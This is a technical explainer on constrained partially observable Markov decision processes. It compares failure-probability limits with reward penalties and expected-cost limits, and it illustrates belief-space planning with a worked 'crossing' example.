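# Constrained POMDPs: planning under failure constraints when the state is hidden, compared with reward penalties

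## Decisions with a hidden state: the background

A constrained partially observable Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot see. The agent must keep within a limit on failure, such as a maximum probability of collision, while collecting as much reward as it can. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) used a model of this kind to plan for an aircraft collision avoidance system and for the safe storage of carbon dioxide. In such problems, the safety of an action depends on facts that the agent can only estimate from noisy measurements. The constrained model adds the limit on failure to an older model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends the Markov decision process (MDP), where nothing is hidden.

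### From the visible state to the hidden one

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an MDP as having four parts: a finite set S of states of the world, a finite set A of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. At each step, the agent sees the current state, picks an action and collects the reward, then the world moves to a new state with the probabilities in T. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so knowing earlier states and actions would not help predict the next state.

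Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate the model with a robot in a large office building. When the robot sets out for the next intersection, it sometimes stays where it is or goes too far. An MDP can represent these errors because T holds a probability for each outcome. But the robot also often does not know where it is, because a corridor may look to it like a corner, or a T-junction like an L-junction, and an MDP cannot represent that uncertainty.

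A POMDP covers this second kind of uncertainty by adding a set Ω of possible observations and an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has taken the world to state s′. The full model is the tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, R, O, γ⟩, where the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A planner also needs the probability b₀(s) of each state s before the first action. The POMDP reduces to an MDP if every observation identifies the state without error. If each observation is equally likely in every state, the agent learns nothing about the state from its observations and has to plan without them.

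Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a frog to explain the difference between an MDP and a POMDP. Ronald Howard had described an MDP as a frog that jumps from lily pad to lily pad. In a POMDP, fog lies over the pond, and the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on. Monahan points out that the decision maker in a POMDP knows the whole model, i.e. the transition, reward and observation probabilities, but not the current state.

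The model has no separate category for actions that gather information. Kaelbling and colleagues hold that every action both changes the world and gives the agent information about it. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives forward may discover a dead end by crashing into it. When crashes count as failures, the agent needs ways to learn about a danger without running into it.

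### Policies and their value

The agent's history at step t is the record of its observations and actions so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy π specifies what the agent does after each possible history. In an MDP, the policy needs only the current state. In a POMDP, the latest observation is a poor substitute for the state, because a robot relying on it alone would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that the best policy may depend on the whole history, whose length grows without bound. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. With three actions and two observations, there are 2 × 6ᵗ of them at step t, or about 121 million at step ten. Planners therefore usually replace the history with the belief, which is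 the probability of each state given that history.

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history. A randomized policy assigns a probability to each action, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities. For a POMDP with a fixed number of steps and a single expected sum of rewards or costs to optimize, some deterministic policy is always optimal, as *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states. This is because the expected sum from a random choice between policies is the average of their separate expected sums, which cannot be better than the best of them. This argument does not hold when a second quantity, such as the probability of failure, has to stay below a limit.

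To compare policies one needs a single figure for each, and the usual figure is the value, the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(b₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the initial state, the transitions, the observations and any random choices the agent makes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. For any γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends. Kaelbling and her co-authors also interpret γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, with rewards kept at full size. In a short problem with a definite end, one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

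### Origins in control theory and operations research

According to the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), Richard Bellman introduced the fully observed model in 1957, and Howard published a seminal study of it in 1960. Control theorists soon took up the hidden state. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, looked for the control rule with the lowest expected cost when the controller has only imperfect measurements of the state. Bowyer (2021) describes the paper's five theorems in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*. The third shows that the problem is equivalent to one with complete information, whose "state" is the probability distribution over the original states. The last two show that the lowest achievable cost lies between the optimal cost when the controller sees the state exactly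 and the optimal cost when it has no measurements, so the difference between the two is the most that any sensor could reduce the expected cost.

Sources differ on who deserves credit for the idea. Bowyer believes that what is now called belief space first appeared in Åström's paper. Monahan begins the history with Shiryaev and Dynkin and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) lists Stratonovich, Åström and Dynkin as the seminal authors from the early 1960s.

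Operations researchers developed ways to compute solutions from the theory. In 1973 Smallwood and Sondik published *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, with machine maintenance as their example. In Bowyer's account, a machine makes one product an hour and contains two parts that can fail independently. The hidden state is the number of failed parts (zero, one or two), and a failed part makes a defective product more likely. Each hour the operator can carry on without examining the product, examine it, stop the machine to inspect the parts and replace any that have failed, or replace both parts without inspection. Smallwood and Sondik outlined an algorithm for any finite number of remaining steps. Sondik's 1978 paper, *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, covers discounted costs without a fixed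 end. In 1998 Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought these techniques to artificial intelligence and added a new exact algorithm.

### Two ways to discourage failure

In all of this work the agent optimizes a single quantity, value. Because value is an average, two policies with the same value can fail at very different rates. Zaccaria and colleagues remark that maximizing reward does not by itself ensure safe behaviour such as avoiding collisions. A designer who wants fewer failures can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a failure occurs and solve an ordinary POMDP, or leave the reward alone and add a separate limit, e.g. that the probability of failure must not exceed some bound Δ. The penalty is convenient because every existing POMDP algorithm still applies. Moss and colleagues argue that the limit is easier for users to set, since industries such as aviation and finance often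 state their requirements as a target failure probability, and that it saves the designer from having to balance penalties against rewards.

The best-known small POMDP, the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, takes the first option. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After each opening, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. The optimal long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, and then open the opposite door. At that point the odds that the agent has the tiger's position right are (0.85/0.15)², or about 32 to 1, so it meets the tiger in about 3% of openings. When listening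 is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five, and the same calculation gives about 4.3%. These percentages aren't set directly but result from the penalty of 100 and the problem's other numbers, so a designer who wanted 1% would have to try a different penalty and solve the problem again.

### The crossing

A smaller problem, the crossing, has few enough policies to list by hand. An agent wants to get to the other side of a passage that is blocked with probability 0.1. It has three actions:

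- GO pays 10 if the passage is clear. If the passage is blocked, GO is a failure and pays 0.
- DETOUR pays 4 and carries no risk.
- LOOK costs 1 and gives a reading, "clear" or "blocked", which is correct 90% of the time whichever is true. The agent can use it once.

GO and DETOUR end the problem, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The hidden part of the state is whether the passage is clear. LOOK does not change the passage, but the agent can use it only once, so the state must also record whether the agent has used it. Otherwise, the next step would depend on the history as well as the current state, which would violate the Markov assumption.

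There are six deterministic plans. The agent can go or detour at once, or it can look first and then choose one of two actions after each of two readings. To go at once earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average and fails with probability 0.1. To detour at once earns 4 and never fails. If the agent looks, goes on "clear" and detours on "blocked", four things can happen:

| Passage | Reading | Probability | Action | Payoff before the cost of LOOK |
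|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | "clear" | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | GO | 10 |
| clear | "blocked" | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | DETOUR | 4 |
| blocked | "blocked" | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | DETOUR | 4 |
| blocked | "clear" | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | GO | 0 (failure) |

The average payoff is 0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 + 0.01 × 0 = 8.82, and subtracting 1 for looking leaves 7.82. Failure occurs only when the passage is blocked and the reading is wrong, which has probability 0.01.

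The other three plans are of no interest. An agent that looks and then goes regardless has paid 1 for nothing (8, with failure probability 0.10), as has one that looks and then detours regardless (3, with 0). Doing the opposite of what the reading suggests earns 3.18 and fails with probability 0.09. This leaves three plans worth comparing:

| Plan | Expected reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
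| Go | 9 | 0.10 |
| Look, then go on "clear" and detour on "blocked" | 7.82 | 0.01 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 |

On reward alone, the agent should go at once, and no improvement of the sensor would change this. Åström's two bounds, applied to rewards instead of costs, show why. An agent with perfect, free information about the passage would go when it is clear and detour when it is blocked, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. An agent with no information earns 9. Information about the passage can therefore raise the expected reward by at most 0.4, while LOOK reduces it by 1. LOOK would make failure ten times less likely, but the reward as it stands includes no penalty for failure beyond the missed payoff.

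Suppose the failure probability may not exceed 0.06. Always going at once would exceed this limit, so the best deterministic plan is to look first, which has an expected reward of 7.82. A randomized policy does better. If the agent tosses a fair coin before it starts and goes at once on heads but looks first on tails, its expected reward is (9 + 7.82)/2 = 8.41 and its failure probability is (0.10 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055, which is within the limit.

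## Writing failure as a constraint

A designer has to define which events count as failures before imposing a limit like the 0.06 in the crossing. Moss and colleagues use a failure set F of state-action pairs. In the crossing, F contains only the pair (blocked, GO), because GO is harmless when the passage is clear and an agent that detours isn't harmed by a blocked passage.

The failure probability of a policy π is the probability that at least one step of the run falls in F:

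P_π(failure | b₀) = P_π[ (sₜ, aₜ) ∈ F for at least one t | b₀ ]

A chance-constrained POMDP (CC-POMDP) adds the set F and a bound Δ to the ordinary model. The task is then to

maximize V^π(b₀) subject to P_π(failure | b₀) ≤ Δ

A policy that meets the bound is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest value. Limits of this form were in use before they were applied to hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) cites 1977 work on the fully observed case. For the hidden-state version, Moss and colleagues cite *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016), which calls the failure probability "execution risk".

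Like the value, the failure probability accounts for every source of chance in a run. It depends on the true states, so a run can contain a failure that the agent never detects, such as an aircraft passing too close to another that its sensors missed. The planner can still compute the probability because it has the model. For a single action, it adds up the belief in the states where that action would fail, which gives 0.1 for GO at the start of the crossing. For longer plans, it combines these probabilities step by step.

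Because the definition requires only "at least one" failing step, a run with ten failures counts the same as a run with one. This works for failures that end the run. Brázdil and colleagues make every failure state a sink, which the agent can't leave and where it earns nothing, as when a robot has destroyed itself. If the run continues after a failure, the agent has no further reason to be careful, and the designer may prefer to limit the number of failures.

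### Limits on expected cost

A constrained POMDP (C-POMDP) limits an average. It has a cost function c(s, a) ≥ 0 besides the reward, and a limit d on the expected discounted sum of costs:

maximize V^π(b₀) subject to E_π[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ d

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) gives the same pair of formulas for the fully observed case. Khonji, Jasour and Williams (2019), in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, use a version with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their example is a battery-powered drone that should survey as much ground as possible on limited energy. Energy suits this kind of limit because every step uses some of it and the total matters more than any one step.

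A failure bound fits into the same form with a suitable cost function. The cost c is 1 for every pair in F and 0 for every other pair, and a failure leads to an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever at no further cost. Without discounting, the total cost of a run is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected total is the failure probability. Setting d = Δ turns the CC-POMDP into a C-POMDP. If rewards should continue after a failure, the designer can let the run continue and add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already failed, which at most doubles the number of states.

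Without the absorbing state (or the flag), the sum counts every failing step, so a policy that fails ten times in a row in 1% of runs has an expected count of 0.1. A limit of 0.05 would rule it out, although its failure probability is only 0.01. The expected count is never below the failure probability, because every run with a failure has a count of at least 1. A limit on the expected count is therefore safe but can be much too strict.

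Khonji and colleagues reach the same result by another route. For each action at the end of each possible history, they calculate how much that action would add to the failure probability. This amount doesn't depend on the rest of the plan, so they can treat it as a cost. The costs of a plan's actions sum to its failure probability, except for any risk already in the initial belief, which they subtract from Δ. In one form of the reduction, the histories become the states of the new problem, so its size grows as fast as the number of histories. The reduction means that any algorithm for C-POMDPs can in principle solve CC-POMDPs. Khonji and colleagues consider the C-POMDP the more general model, since its costs can take values that no failure probability would produce.

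A failure set can also describe events that depend on a whole run. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) limits the probability that the total payoff falls short of a threshold. To write this as a CC-POMDP, the state must include the running total, so that the shortfall is a property of a state. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) similarly limits the probability that an AI agent working over several turns exceeds its budget. The limit applies to each possible budget separately, so an agent can't make up for frequent overspending on small budgets by being careful with large ones.

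### What discounting does to a failure

The two models are equivalent only if γ = 1 for the cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure at step 50 adds 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 to the sum, compared with 1 for a failure at step 0. A policy that fails at step 50 in three runs out of four therefore has an expected discounted cost of 0.058 and satisfies a limit of 0.06.

This is correct if γ is the probability that the run continues after each step, which is the second interpretation Kaelbling and colleagues give it. The discounted sum is then the probability that the agent fails before the run ends. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) likewise states that the discounted and undiscounted forms agree when the length of the run is random in this way. With γ = 0.95, the average run would last 20 steps and few would reach step 50. But a designer who chose 0.95 because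 early rewards are worth more than late ones has not claimed that the mission will be that short, and a collision at step 50 does as much damage as one at step 1.

A designer can keep the discount and tighten the limit. If the mission lasts no longer than step 50, every failure has a weight of at least 0.077, so a limit of 0.06 × 0.077 ≈ 0.0046 on the discounted cost guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.06. But this limit also excludes a policy that fails at the first step with probability 0.01, which is well within the intended bound of 0.06. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, but that the two are not equivalent.

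A simpler remedy is to discount the reward but not the cost, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. With an absorbing failure state, the undiscounted cost can't exceed 1 however long the run lasts. Even an algorithm named for a bound on probability may discount the cost, so its convention is worth checking. For example, the search procedure of Moss and colleagues has an optional discount on future failure probability, and any setting below 1 makes late failures look rarer than they are.

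### What "hard" can mean

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* reserves the word "hard" for constraints that "must hold always, not just on average". Moss and colleagues, however, call a safety constraint hard when it limits the planner to actions whose estimated failure probability is at most Δ. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, use the word for a limit on the average of the worst cases. Most work called "constrained" tolerates some failure, so an agent can satisfy its constraint and still crash occasionally, and readers have to check the formula to see how much failure is allowed.

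| Requirement | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| No failure in any possible run | No run that can occur contains a pair in F |
| No failure, with probability one | P(failure) = 0 |
| Limited failure probability | P(failure) ≤ Δ |
| Limited expected cost | E[total cost] ≤ d |
| Limited tail | Average loss in the worst 1 − β of runs ≤ a limit |
| Limited risk within each belief | With probability at least 1 − ε, every belief on the way gives safety a probability of at least δ |

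**Certainty.** In a model with finitely many states and observations, never entering a failure set is equivalent to avoiding it with probability one, because any failure happens at a finite step and every possible sequence of events up to that step has positive probability. Certainty and probability one differ for tasks without a deadline. If a door opens on each attempt with probability one half, an agent that keeps trying will get through with probability one, although an endless run of failed attempts remains possible.

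Noisy sensing often makes both unattainable. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, use the fact that success with probability one depends only on which states the belief leaves possible, not on how likely each one is. After a "clear" reading in the crossing, the passage is blocked with probability 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. A hundred "clear" readings in a row would make this probability tiny but not zero, so the agent must detour for a reward of 4, as if it had no sensor. A sensor with one-sided errors would change this. If a blocked passage never gave the reading "clear", the agent could safely go on "clear", even if the sensor often reported clear passages as blocked.

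Guaranteeing success can depend as much on having a safe detour as on sensing the state. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. The action it must take in one state would lead, in the other, to a state it can't recover from. When the agent can't rule out either state, no policy is certain to succeed, even though an agent that saw the state would always succeed.

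**A bound on the probability of failure** of Δ = 0.01 permits one run in a hundred to fail, but doesn't limit how severe those failures are. In the crossing example, it allows the agent to look first and go if the sensor reads "clear". A noisier sensor still restricts what the agent can achieve, because it raises the failure probability of every plan that relies on it. Without DETOUR, an agent that had to get across would fail with probability 0.1 whatever the sensor read, so no plan could satisfy a bound below 0.1.

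Planners need some rule for such cases. Brázdil and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest risk and break ties by choosing the one with the highest reward. Khonji and colleagues allow the plan to stop early when it has used up its permitted risk. They interpret the missing action as a safe manoeuvre, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface, so this works only if the system has such a manoeuvre. Moss and colleagues adjust the threshold during the search, because under a very strict Δ the planner may find no permissible action.

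A probability guarantee also depends on what is treated as random. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), a robot completes its task safely with probability at least 1 − α, where the planning problem is drawn at random. If the robot is equally likely to work in any of a hundred buildings, it could fail every time in one of them and still meet a 99% guarantee of this kind, because the guarantee need not hold for each building separately.

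**A bound on expected cost.** When cost measures damage, a limit on the average still allows rare runs with heavy damage. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the agent goes left five times and then right, so every run has exactly 5 units of damage. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, the paper's policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It also earns 5 on average, but about one run in six has no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units. Going left exactly five times would also satisfy the limit on the expectation and earn the same, so that limit does not distinguish between the two policies.

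*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the stricter limit, which bounds the accumulated cost of every run with probability one, as a separate formulation. This limit also allows damage up to a fixed amount. Noise can make it impossible to meet, as with any other requirement of certainty. A limit on expected cost is easier to meet, and has no solution only when even the most cautious policy has an expected cost above d.

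Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. Enwerem and colleagues apply it to a safety margin M, the smallest distance from violation during a planned stretch of motion, which is negative if a violation occurs. They require the CVaR of −M to be at most 0, which implies a safety probability of at least β. For example, if β is 0.95, the margin must average at least 0 in the worst 5% of cases. The mildest of those cases is then safe, and so are the other 95%, because their margins are at least as large.

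A limit on CVaR also rules out some policies that a bound on probability would accept. Suppose two controllers keep 10 mm clear of an obstacle in 96% of runs. In the other 4%, one overshoots by 1 mm and the other by 100 mm. Both satisfy the probability bound Δ = 0.05. The worst 5% of runs consists of the 4% with violations and a further 1% with 10 mm to spare, so the average overshoot is (4 × 1 − 1 × 10)/5 = −1.2 mm for the first controller and (4 × 100 − 1 × 10)/5 = 78 mm for the second. Only the first passes the CVaR limit. All-or-nothing failures, such as the one in the crossing, do not vary in severity, so for them a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a bound on probability.

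Enwerem and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated robot arm that places a box in a shelf slot with 8.75 mm of clearance on each side. The initial uncertainty about the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm, so if the arm aimed at the camera's first estimate, the sideways error would exceed the clearance almost half the time. They therefore regard safety in this task as inherently probabilistic. When they raised β from 0.50 to 0.95, successful placements rose from six to nine out of eleven, and trials with outside contact fell from three to none. Eleven trials without contact are still compatible with a true contact rate of over 20%. Enwerem and colleagues also say that the controller approximates the constraint using samples and a penalty, and doesn't guarantee it.

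Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint averages over the observations the agent might receive. In the crossing example, an agent that looks and then crosses regardless of what it sees fails with probability 0.1, so a bound of Δ = 0.1 accepts this plan. That probability averages over the 82% of runs in which the agent crosses with a 1.2% risk of failure and the 18% in which it has just read "blocked" and crosses with a 50% risk. Some algorithms reduce the averaging by imposing the bound again at every later belief.

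Zhitnikov and Indelman use two numbers, δ and ε, instead. With probability at least 1 − ε over the observations, every belief along the way must give the safe states a probability of at least δ. Adapted to the crossing, the constraint could require a probability of at least δ = 0.95 that the passage is clear whenever the agent goes. A plan to look and then go whatever the reading breaks this requirement in 18% of runs, so ε = 0.1 rules it out and ε = 0.2 allows it. Even ε = 0 allows the agent to go after a "clear" reading, though it fails in 1.2% of those cases. With δ = 0.99 the agent can't go at all, because the sensor isn't accurate enough for one reading to raise the probability of a clear passage above 0.988. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) also defines constraints on beliefs, for agents trained to satisfy them.

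### Each step or the whole mission

A bound on the risk of each step is easier to check than the same bound on the whole mission, but it allows a much higher chance of failure. With a 1% risk at each of 100 independent steps, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the risk of the whole mission to 1% would require a risk of only about 0.01% per step.

Several planning methods apply their risk bounds to parts of a mission. *PRISM* (2026) describes planners that build a route from short manoeuvres between beliefs and guarantee the chance constraint on each manoeuvre. It also describes planners that tighten the constraint at every time step according to the current uncertainty. A route of twenty manoeuvres with a 1% risk each can have a total risk of 18% if the risks are independent, and up to 20% if they are not.

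The 63% figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent. This is doubtful when the state is hidden, because one unknown fact may decide the outcome of many steps. Suppose the agent in the crossing goes through the same passage 100 times without checking whether it is blocked. If the passage is permanently blocked or permanently clear, the probability of any failure is 10%, the same as for one attempt. If the passage is blocked or clear independently each time, failure is almost certain. Judged from the start, each step has a 10% risk in both cases, so a planner can't calculate the mission risk from the step risks alone.

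The mission risk is at most the sum of the step risks, and this holds without any assumption. Enwerem and colleagues use this to extend their guarantee from one planned stretch of motion to many. If the controller plans T times and each plan is safe with probability β, then all of them are safe with probability at least 1 − T(1 − β). At β = 0.90, this bound falls to zero at the tenth plan. The controller makes a new plan for every 50 milliseconds of motion, so the guarantee lasts less than half a second. To cover ten seconds with an overall probability of 0.90, β would have to be 0.9995. They note that the sum can be far too pessimistic, since successive plans overlap and it counts much of the same risk more than once.

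A constraint on the average over time is weaker still. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* replaces the chance constraint with one on cumulative cost, because a learner without a model cannot directly optimize the probability. Every policy that meets the original constraint meets the replacement, but some policies that meet the replacement violate the original. For example, an agent that must be safe in 99% of steps on average can be unsafe at exactly one step in every run of 100. The paper adds extra slack to the constraint to preserve the original guarantee up to a chosen time.

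Step bounds can also be too strict. A mission with one step at a 3% risk and 99 harmless ones satisfies a mission bound of 5% but violates a step bound of 1%. Under a mission bound, the agent can take its risk where it brings the most reward. A step bound is more useful when nobody knows how long the system will run, since any constant risk per independent step eventually leads to failure.

### Where the number comes from

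In aviation, the number comes from the target level of safety, the highest accident rate that the responsible authority accepts, usually per flight hour. Authorities generally start from the accident record, decide how low the rate should be in future, and divide that rate among the possible causes, such as collisions.

A collision-avoidance planner deals with one encounter at a time, so a failure rate per flight hour has to be converted into a failure probability per encounter, Δ. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share for collisions is one in 100 million flight hours and that an aircraft has a dangerous encounter once in 1,000 hours. The system may then fail in one encounter out of 100,000, so Δ = 0.00001. If an encounter takes 40 decisions, the average risk per decision must be no more than 0.00000025. If dangerous encounters turn out to be ten times as frequent, Δ has to be ten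 times smaller to meet the same target, even if the encounters themselves are no different.

A bound this small is also hard to verify. Concluding with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.00001 requires about 300,000 simulated encounters without a collision, and even then the result applies only to the simulator. If the sensor's error rate is 10% in the model but 12% in reality, the policy that looks first in the crossing actually fails in 1.2% of runs, which violates the 1% bound it satisfies in the model.

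## Why the plan is made over beliefs

A bound on failure applies to the true states the agent passes through, none of which it sees. In the crossing, its only evidence about the passage is the initial probability of 0.1 and at most one reading. To judge whether GO is safe enough, the agent has to turn this evidence into a belief.

### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o. Kaelbling and colleagues derive the new belief b′ from Bayes' rule:

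b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ after the action, before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

LOOK leaves the passage as it is, so the prediction equals the old belief, 0.1 for blocked and 0.9 for clear. After a "clear" reading, the products are 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for blocked and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for clear. They add up to 0.82, so the probability that the passage is blocked falls from 0.1 to 0.01/0.82 ≈ 0.0122. After a "blocked" reading, both products are 0.09, so the probability rises to 0.5. Half of all "blocked" readings are false, even though the sensor is right 90% of the time, because blocked passages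 are rare.

The average of the two new beliefs, weighted by how often each reading occurs, is 0.82 × 0.0122 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.1, the same as before. Looking separates the runs in which going is dangerous from those in which it is not, but it doesn't make the passage any safer.

When actions change the state, an agent can learn even from an observation that looks uninformative. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot stands in one of four cells in a row. The third cell from the west is the goal, and the other three look the same. The action EAST moves the robot east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, and the robot stays put if there is no cell in that direction. At first, the three ordinary cells are equally likely. If the robot goes east and doesn't see the goal, their probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 from west to east. After a second attempt with the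 same result, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably at the eastern end.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that further detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the current state. This follows from the Markov assumption, under which the past matters only through the probabilities of the current state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same prospects under the same later plan, including the same probability of failure from then on. If the agent in the crossing could look twice, with independent errors, one "clear" and one "blocked" would bring the belief back to 0.1 in either order, so the agent would not need to remember which came first.

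The belief is only sufficient if the agent computes it with the right model, including the sensor's true error rate.

### A fully observed problem over beliefs

The agent can't see the state, but it always knows its own belief. Åström proved that a POMDP can therefore be turned into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The actions stay the same, and the reward for an action is its average over the belief, ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). After an action, each possible observation leads to one new belief, so the observation is the only chance event. From the initial belief in the crossing, LOOK changes the belief to 0.0122 with probability 0.82 and to 0.5 with probability 0.18.

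Under this reward function, the agent cannot raise its reward by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the function may seem strange because it appears to allow this. The update rule determines the agent's belief, and if the model is correct, that belief matches how often each state really occurs.

Failure carries over in the same way. Moss and colleagues define the immediate failure probability as the belief's total mass on the states in which the action fails:

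F_b(b, a) = sum of b(s) over all states s with (s, a) in F

For GO, this is 0.1 at the start, 0.0122 after a "clear" reading and 0.5 after a "blocked" one. For LOOK and DETOUR, it is always 0. The plan to look first uses GO only after a "clear" reading, so its failure probability is 0.82 × 0.0122 = 0.01, which matches the earlier count of all four outcomes.

If the agent can fail at more than one step, the probability of failing now or later is p + (1 − p)p′, where p is the probability of failing now and p′ is the probability of failing later given no failure now. Moss and colleagues use this formula in their search and derive it by assuming that present and future failures are independent. If a single hidden fact decides both, p′ has to take the agent's survival into account. For example, if the agent plans to go twice through a passage that has a 0.1 probability of being permanently blocked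 and is otherwise permanently clear, a safe first trip proves that the passage is clear. So p′ is 0 and the total probability of failure is 0.1. Using p′ = 0.1 would incorrectly give 0.19.

A plan over beliefs specifies an action for every degree of uncertainty, and we can work out the plan for the crossing by hand. Let q be the probability, before the first action, that the passage is blocked.

| Plan | Expected reward | Failure probability | Best on reward alone | Best with a failure limit of 0.06 |
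|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 − 10q | q | q below 0.38 | q up to 0.06 |
| Look, then follow the reading | 8.4 − 5.8q | 0.1q | q from 0.38 to 0.76 | q from 0.06 to 0.60 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | q above 0.76 | q above 0.60 |

The last column covers deterministic plans only. With the limit, the agent starts looking at a much lower level of doubt and gives up on the passage sooner. At q = 0.7, for example, looking has the higher expected reward (4.34 compared with 4) but would fail in 7% of runs.

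Each reward in the table is a straight line in q. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, for POMDPs in general, the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief. The best achievable value over a fixed number of steps is therefore the upper edge of a set of lines (or planes, with more states), which is convex. In their interpretation, an agent in the middle of the belief space is too uncertain to choose its actions well, whereas an agent near a corner knows roughly what to do. Moving towards a corner is worthwhile if the gain in value is larger than the reward lost in gathering the information.

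### Planning with less than the belief

Tracking beliefs and planning with them takes a lot of computation, and several simpler methods avoid using beliefs at least partly. These methods often achieve good rewards, but they tend to discard the information that a failure bound depends on.

The crudest method is to pick the most likely state and act as if it were true. In the crossing, the most likely state is a clear passage, so the agent goes and fails 10% of the time. It would also go if the probability of a clear passage were only 0.51. It has no reason to look first, since it treats the state as known. *Timely Monitoring of Dynamic Sources with Observations from Multiple Wireless Sensors* (2020) points out that such an agent can get stuck, because its belief may never change if it takes no action that gathers information. With a failure bound of 0.01, states with a probability of only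 2% or 3% can matter, but this method usually ignores them because they are rarely the most likely.

Another method is to react to the latest observation alone. If the agent can again look twice at the same passage, with independent errors, and goes if the second reading is "clear", it fails in 1% of runs, the same rate as with a single reading. In nine out of ten of these failures, the first reading was "blocked" and the agent had forgotten it. An agent that remembers both readings and goes only if both are "clear" fails in 0.1% of runs. Kaelbling and colleagues add that policies without memory tend to get trapped in loops, and that some randomness in choosing actions helps them escape, but randomness doesn't recover the forgotten reading.

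A more refined shortcut is QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced. The planner first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value V(s) for each state. It then scores each action by

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

and chooses the action with the highest average score Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a). The method does use the whole belief for the current step, but it assumes that the agent will see the true state from the next step on.

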